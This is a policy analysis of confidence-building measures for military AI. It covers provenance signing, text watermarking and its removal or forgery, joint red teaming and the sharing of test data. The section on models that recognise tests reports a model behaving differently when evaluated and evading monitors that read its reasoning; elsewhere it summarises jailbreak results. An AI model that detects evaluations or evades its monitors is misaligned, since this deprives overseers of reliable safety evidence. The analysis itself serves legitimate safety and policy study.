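Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, which none of these assessors can do. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked almost the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that such verification works because trained experts can independently validate a physical measurement against an objective standard. Nobody has a comparable way to tell in advance that an AI system will do harm. Research that tries to reverse-engineer models into parts people can understand has not yet produced evidence that all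 experts would accept.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI. Inspectors could use a neutron detector to identify the missile, but not to learn whether anyone meant to fire it. Governments can make physical checks on AI too, such as counting chips, but the number of chips reveals little about a model's behaviour. A card makes claims that are harder to check, about what a system will do in situations its developer may never have tried. Workshop participants therefore wanted rivals to support their cards with joint red teaming.

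### Companies as parties

A rival would also want to know what a company allows armed forces to do with its models. Sarah Shoker, who often gave feedback on such policies at OpenAI, left the company in June 2025. Around the end of February 2026, she wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the leading AI companies have no coherent policies on military use. She thought the policies were deliberately vague and changed often, which preserves "optionality" for the companies' leaders.

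Shoker's best evidence is OpenAI's record. The company prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped the prohibition in 2024. AI Now Institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, who found the remaining language vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. By February 2026 the Pentagon was using OpenAI's models in a drone swarm trial. A spokesperson said the use would have to comply with the usage policy, but Shoker pointed out that compliance depends on whether a tool that turns spoken orders into digital instructions counts as part of a weapon. OpenAI then accepted a contract allowing "all lawful purposes".

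Anthropic refused that wording, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested he might support fully autonomous weapons in some cases once the technology was reliable enough, so Anthropic's position could change too. Shoker was giving her own opinions and drawing on public reporting, but the changes at OpenAI are documented.

A policy that a company can rewrite overnight does not make its conduct predictable, so it is of little use as a CBM. Companies could make their policies more predictable by publishing dated versions and announcing changes in advance, much as governments announce missile launches. But they would still have limited control over military use, because the armed forces can choose other suppliers. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the US military has authorised eight companies for its classified networks, which leaves each one with less power to enforce its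 own rules. Companies can therefore reasonably join a CBM about things they control, such as test results or the marking of generated images, but a commitment about military use has to come from a government.

The proceedings suggest some modest disclosures. A state could publish its procedure for approving AI systems, list the capabilities that need extra approval, or just name the officials responsible. Shoker and colleagues thought that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, had made some progress in this direction. But Shoker notes in a later article that people still disagree about what human supervision of a weapon means in practice.

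### Signed records and signals in the content

The proceedings propose two techniques for establishing where content came from, and they are easy to confuse.

The first is a signed record of origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains the main standard. It works as follows:

1. A camera or program computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
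2. It writes a manifest containing the hash and a statement of where the file came from, such as the AI model that made it, and how it was edited.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer holds.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed.

A valid signature proves who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. The signature is also easily lost, because a screenshot does not include the manifest that holds it.

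A watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. Following C2PA, the proceedings call a cryptographic hash a "hard" binding and a watermark a "soft" one, and say that watermarks are more easily undermined. This is a little misleading, because an attacker can remove either, and a hard binding is meant to break when the file changes. A soft binding is meant to survive changes so that software can find a lost manifest.

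### A text watermark in numbers

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known watermark for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It applies to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words make it easier to follow:

1. Before the model writes each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
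2. It raises the scores of the green words slightly, and the model chooses as usual. Where only one word will do, as with "Kong" after "Hong", the model still writes it, even if it is red.
3. Later, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words in a text.
4. They compare the count with chance. A writer who does not know the lists will use green words about half the time.

An ordinary text of 200 words has 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1. If a text has 140, its score is z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7, which roughly one ordinary text in a hundred million would reach by chance. If someone then paraphrases the text and 110 green words are left, the score falls to z ≈ 1.4, which about one ordinary text in twelve would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, or 129 green words out of 200, so the paraphrased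 text would not be detected.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts even without an attacker. If 70% of the words are green, as in the first case, a text needs 100 words to reach the threshold. A 50-word message scores only 2.8, and many messages in a crisis are shorter.

The proceedings describe watermarking as embedding "low probability sequences of tokens" in a model's output. That does not fit this scheme, in which each green word can be a likely choice and only the total number of green words is improbable. Shoker and colleagues also write that a watermark can confirm the integrity of a text and identify who deployed the model. This watermark cannot confirm integrity the way a signature can, because someone could change a crucial "not" and barely change the score. It shows only that the writer probably used a model with a particular key. To identify the customer, the company would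 need a separate key for each customer or its own records.

Anyone with the secret key needed to check this kind of watermark can also forge it, so the United States could not safely give the key to China. C2PA signatures avoid this problem because they are checked with a public key, which cannot be used to make them.

### Removal and forgery

The proceedings are right that watermarks are not tamper-proof, citing paraphrasing for text and JPEG compression for some images. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) later strengthened this point by proving that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark by making many small changes and keeping those that preserve quality. Better engineering can make removal harder but cannot prevent it unless the assumptions fail. Watermarks are even easier to avoid with open models, because whoever runs one can leave out the watermarking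 step.

Forging a watermark may be worse than removing one in a crisis, because someone could put an AI watermark on a genuine warning so that the recipient dismisses it. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that, for less than $50, they could learn enough about leading text watermarking schemes to forge or remove the mark with an average success rate above 80%. Signatures can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its cameras' signing feature after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not taken.

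### The Zelenskyy deepfake

Labelling works when the people making the content are willing to be honest or do not bother to cheat. The fake surrender video of President Zelenskyy, which hackers put on the website of a Ukrainian television channel in March 2022, is therefore a hard case for watermarks. Its makers wanted people to believe it, so they had no reason to use a generator that marks its output and would have wanted to remove any mark.

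A state can protect itself against impostors by signing its own messages. If Ukraine had signed every presidential video with C2PA and told everyone to expect this, the missing signature would have been a warning. According to the proceedings, states can commit to such technologies unilaterally. This makes the proposal one of the more practical in the paper, because a government benefits from signing its statements whether or not its rivals do the same.

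Signing would not have helped everyone, because a soldier watching a clip on his phone is unlikely to check a certificate. The fake Zelenskyy video was crude, Ukrainian officials had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelenskyy quickly posted a denial. Signing is better suited to messages between governments, whose staff can check every one. Governments would have to guard their keys well, because a forged order with a valid signature would be far more convincing than an unsigned deepfake.

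Some states will not want provenance measures or watermarks. Shoker and colleagues note that governments like cyber operations partly because they are hard to trace, and may use generated content for the same reason. An intelligence service that labelled its own fakes would defeat their purpose. If all of a leader's official videos were signed, the leader could also more easily disown an embarrassing recording that is genuine but unsigned.

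### Adoption and labelling law

Companies have widely adopted C2PA, but viewers often do not see the provenance data. OpenAI and Google attach signed records to generated images, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, on sale since 2025, sign ordinary photographs. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-generated, and none of the eight kept the data intact.

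By December 2026 labelling was a legal duty in several places:

| Rules | Start | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata to generated content |
| EU AI Act | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market | Developers must put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video |
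| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Developers of generators with over a million monthly users must put hidden origin data in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |
| California, large platforms | January 2027 | Platforms must show users origin data and not knowingly strip it out |

The EU also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. California's rules do not cover text, where watermarks are weakest. The state's rule for platforms addresses the failure the Washington Post found, but it will not help with files that arrive without provenance data.

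These laws should make honest commercial content easier to recognise, but they do little to constrain states. The EU's act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's law applies to generators that the public can use, so a defence ministry that makes a fake video with its own model breaks neither law.

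## Joint red teaming, table-top exercises and shared test data

A government that reads a rival's system card has to take the developer's word for the test results. Workshop participants therefore wanted rivals to do some of their testing and planning together. In joint red teaming, each side learns what a model can do when people try to misuse it. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis and learn how the other side would respond. Shared test data lets developers check whether their safeguards meet the same standard. These activities require more contact than publishing a document, and Shoker and colleagues warn that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

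### Two precedents for red teaming

The proceedings mention an upcoming public exercise, which took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers collected over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to their summary, which is reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

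Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The judges accepted 76% of attempts to produce faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Making the chatbots break their own rules was much harder. The best methods looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or sounding like an authority on the subject. This supports the workshop's view that people with little background in machine learning can red-team a language model, so diplomats and officers could take part.

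The DEF CON data did not show which company's model produced each text. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others added extra filters. Anonymity presumably made it easier for competitors to take part, but a defence ministry would want to know about a particular model. DEF CON's 2024 exercise came closer to what the workshop needed, because the organisers asked participants to find flaws that the model's card did not mention (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is a winner's account). Rivals could check each other's model cards in the same way.

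The other precedent is Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, in which teams defend computer networks against a red team. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. Locked Shields shows that a large multinational exercise is feasible among allies and partners, but one among rivals would be harder. Shoker and colleagues suggest adding foundation models to Locked Shields. They also suggest that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) could host a red-teaming exercise alongside the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The second idea seems better for building confidence between rivals, since the United States, Russia and China all take part in those talks.

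### Test results as military data

In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues developed red teaming into a modern version of the Cold War data exchange. States would share red-team findings and evaluation scores, as they once shared troop numbers. They argue that states are very unlikely to commit to a code of conduct without a "scientific baseline", because each could bluff about what its AI can do. Tests can supply this baseline and, like system cards, reveal little about how a developer built a model. States could start with private exercises, in which they watch a model respond in a controlled setting, and exchange the red team's prompts later if they came to trust each other.

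The article also partly addresses a weakness of hotlines, which is that a caller can blame any incident on software. A state's claim of a malfunction would be more credible if it had disclosed the flaw before the incident. A state planning a deniable attack could disclose a convenient flaw first, but it would then have to explain why it had kept using a system it knew was faulty.

The annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are a closer precedent than missile notifications, because American satellites can confirm a Russian missile launch but not a test score. The precedent is discouraging. In the UNIDIR report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, Ioana Puscas (2024) calls the submissions "rather scant and inconsistent". She writes that some states lack trained staff, but that unwillingness is the bigger problem. States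 also submit wrong information by accident because their agencies fail to coordinate, which can reduce trust in the whole process. A ministry could reduce trust in the same way by sending scores for the wrong version of a model.

Joint exercises are better than exchanged scores in this respect because the visitors can ask their own questions. However, the visitors still cannot tell whether the model in the exercise is the one the other side uses.

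### Joint tests since the workshop

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could complete the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping a password secret but easier to "jailbreak", or talk out of their safety training, than its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time on questions designed to expose invented facts. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

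It is encouraging that two competitors published unflattering results about each other without handing over their models. The exercise also exposed a problem that states would face, which is that the choice of who writes a shared test can affect which model does better. In one test, OpenAI used conversations that its red teamers had written to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had designed the attacks for Claude. A government that wrote the shared test could instead favor its own model by avoiding that model's weak points. Rivals would therefore need to write the test together or each contribute half.

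Government institutes have tested models together too. Their international network held joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The third tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led, and tests on cybersecurity, which Britain led. In the fraud and leak tests, two agents attempted the same tasks in nine languages, and two other models and human annotators judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The institutes were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the scores.

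China did not take part, although Mandarin was one of the languages. The listed participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States was not listed either, although it belongs to the network. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, it had ten members, none of them Chinese, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The US-China dialogue was supposed to cover methods of testing models, but neither government appears to have announced a joint test, so cooperation has so far been between the governments with the least need to build confidence.

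### Models that recognise tests

Shoker and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that tests give only a partial view of a model, because testers cannot try enough prompts to find everything it can do. A more serious problem has since become apparent, which is that a model may know when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

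Volkswagen once programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model might also behave differently when tested, even if its developer didn't intend it to, and a formal exercise between two governments would probably be easy to detect. Rivals should therefore give more weight to dangerous behaviour found in a joint test than to a clean result.

### A table-top scenario

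People can hold a table-top exercise without a model. It suits "track 2" diplomacy, in which retired officials and academics meet unofficially. Suppose the organisers give American and Chinese teams this story:

1. An American surveillance drone receives an order to leave the area around a Chinese destroyer, but turns back towards the ship.
2. A recording appears online in which an American admiral seems to tell the operators to "stay on target". Nobody knows whether it is genuine.
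3. An AI system summarises the reports for a Chinese commander and concludes that an attack is likely.
4. Each team has twenty minutes to write down whom it would call, what would convince it that the drone had malfunctioned, and what it would do if nobody answered.

The teams then compare their plans. The American team might have planned to send a second drone to find out what was wrong with the first, while the Chinese team had decided to treat a second drone as proof of an attack. The Chinese team might explain that only Beijing could discuss the incident and that a reply would take six hours, while the Americans had allowed one hour. Both sides would have learned something that could prevent a war without revealing how good their own drones or models are, because the organisers invented the ones in the scenario.

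The players might not be the people who would decide in a real crisis, and they could lie about their plans. Honesty is also risky, because a navy that learned exactly what its rival would tolerate could do everything just short of that. Shoker and colleagues note that states already exploit doubt about what counts as escalation. The teams can limit this risk by discussing whom to call and how long a reply takes, while leaving their exact thresholds vague.

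### Refusals and export law

Shoker and colleagues propose that AI developers share sets of prompts for testing whether models refuse requests when answering could cause harm, including prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear science. Two companies could give their models the same requests, such as requests for help spreading a disease, and compare how often each model refused. The set would also need harmless questions about disease, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Small companies would benefit most because they cannot afford large groups of outside experts.

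American export law hinders red teaming because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict sharing weapons-related technical information with foreigners. Many companies avoid the problem by red teaming only with information that the rules do not cover, so their tests may miss some of the most dangerous knowledge. Model refusals also protect only against known dangers, and a future model might discover a new toxic compound.

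The workshop proposed starting early, with public but hard-to-find information, before models played a larger part in discovery. The United States has since moved towards more secrecy. In August 2026 a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the White House's wish to keep details of its evaluations classified.

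### When the finding is dangerous

Sharing test data relies on the premise that safety research and performance research are largely separate. Shoker and colleagues support this premise by observing that a model's performance can improve with little change in its safety. For example, a model can learn more nuclear physics while remaining about as likely to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. They add that companies often publish their safety research, which they would be unlikely to do if it helped competitors.

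This argument does not fully support the proposal. Although performance can improve without safety, a safety finding may still reveal something about performance. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to measure what it knows about weapons. Their questions and answers can then be used to instruct a person or train another model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry ministry (ISED), therefore recommends withholding hazardous test sets and adversarial techniques from the public. It also warns that developers can train on published questions, which makes later scores meaningless.

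The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests, from an industry group of leading AI developers, divides the information by audience:

| Audience | Examples of what it may see |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general method, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
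| Those responsible for protecting the model, and in some cases governments | Specific vulnerabilities, private datasets, training data |

Who should see a test result can depend on what it is. A developer could publish a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but might keep most of the details private if the model had it. This makes sense for public safety, but it makes confidence-building harder, because a rival would receive details only when they were reassuring and would soon learn to treat silence as bad news. A "trusted network" also excludes the rivals that most need reassurance. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the British and American institutes share some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case in their dealings with the international network, which does not include China.

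A real case arose in cryptography in December 2026. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research after they told the US government about weaknesses it had found, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

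The same cryptographic weakness is a safety finding for people who rely on the code and a capability for people who want to break it. If code-breaking counts as performance research, as Shoker and colleagues could argue, then so does any test for a dangerous ability, including the hazardous-science tests they want to share. To Beijing, the restriction also means that an American intelligence agency may know something useful about other countries' encryption. The companies' secrecy does not build confidence, though they have good reasons for it.

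*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. She points out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy does little more than allow time for repairs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach for biology, where developers could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as twelve months. Governments could adapt this by telling a rival which system to replace, and by when, but not how the attack works, although even this would show the rival's experts where to look.

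The premise therefore holds for much of what the workshop proposed sharing, such as test methods, emergency procedures and how often a model's output contains made-up facts. It fails for some findings in biology and chemistry, for which the proceedings proposed common tests, and in computer security, which they left out. Rivals can still compare methods in those fields, or overall refusal rates, without exchanging the dangerous test questions.

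### Who would run it, and why join

Somebody would have to organise the exercises and look after the data. Workshop participants suggested new offices inside existing agencies, such as the White House's science and technology office and its counterparts abroad. They also considered international institutions that would oversee compliance and distribute benefits. Two breakout groups independently compared such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an analogy that the proceedings call "potentially problematic". One problem is that a model, unlike nuclear material, is a file that its owner can copy in secret.

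The proposed reward resembles the nuclear bargain too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Under the workshop's proposal, states that followed the monitoring rules would first get access to testing infrastructure, then to data and subsidies for young companies. This might attract a country with few AI experts of its own. It would do little for the United States or China, which already have plenty of data, as Shoker and colleagues admit. The nuclear bargain had the same limit, since it was aimed at countries without the bomb. Washington and Beijing lack reliable information about each other, so a reciprocal exchange would probably attract them more than a shared pool of data, though each would still want the other to go first.

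The proceedings identify two further obstacles. Diplomats may not know what companies in their own country can do, which makes it hard to give assurances abroad. Weaker states may fear that transparency would make their disadvantage permanent.

### What states said in 2024

UNIDIR put some of these questions to governments at a closed workshop in late May 2024. Delegates came from every UN regional group, and Puscas does not say how many states they represented. They rated a list of possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and for expected impact. These are some of the average scores:

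| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
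| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates considered military talks both acceptable and useful, and a table-top exercise would fit into them easily, so this is the most encouraging result for the workshop's ideas. New institutions scored badly overall, which is a poor sign for an "IAEA for AI", although some respondents rated them highly. Puscas suggests that states feared duplicating existing work and that small delegations could not staff another forum. Delegates also wanted help for countries that do not develop AI, so the offer of testing infrastructure might appeal to them.

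Puscas warns that the results are only illustrative and that a larger group might have answered differently. Small gaps between the averages mean little, particularly without knowing the number of respondents. The delegates were also rating UNIDIR's list, not the six measures from the 2023 workshop. They were not asked about letting a rival test one's model, which is much harder than publishing best practices for testing.
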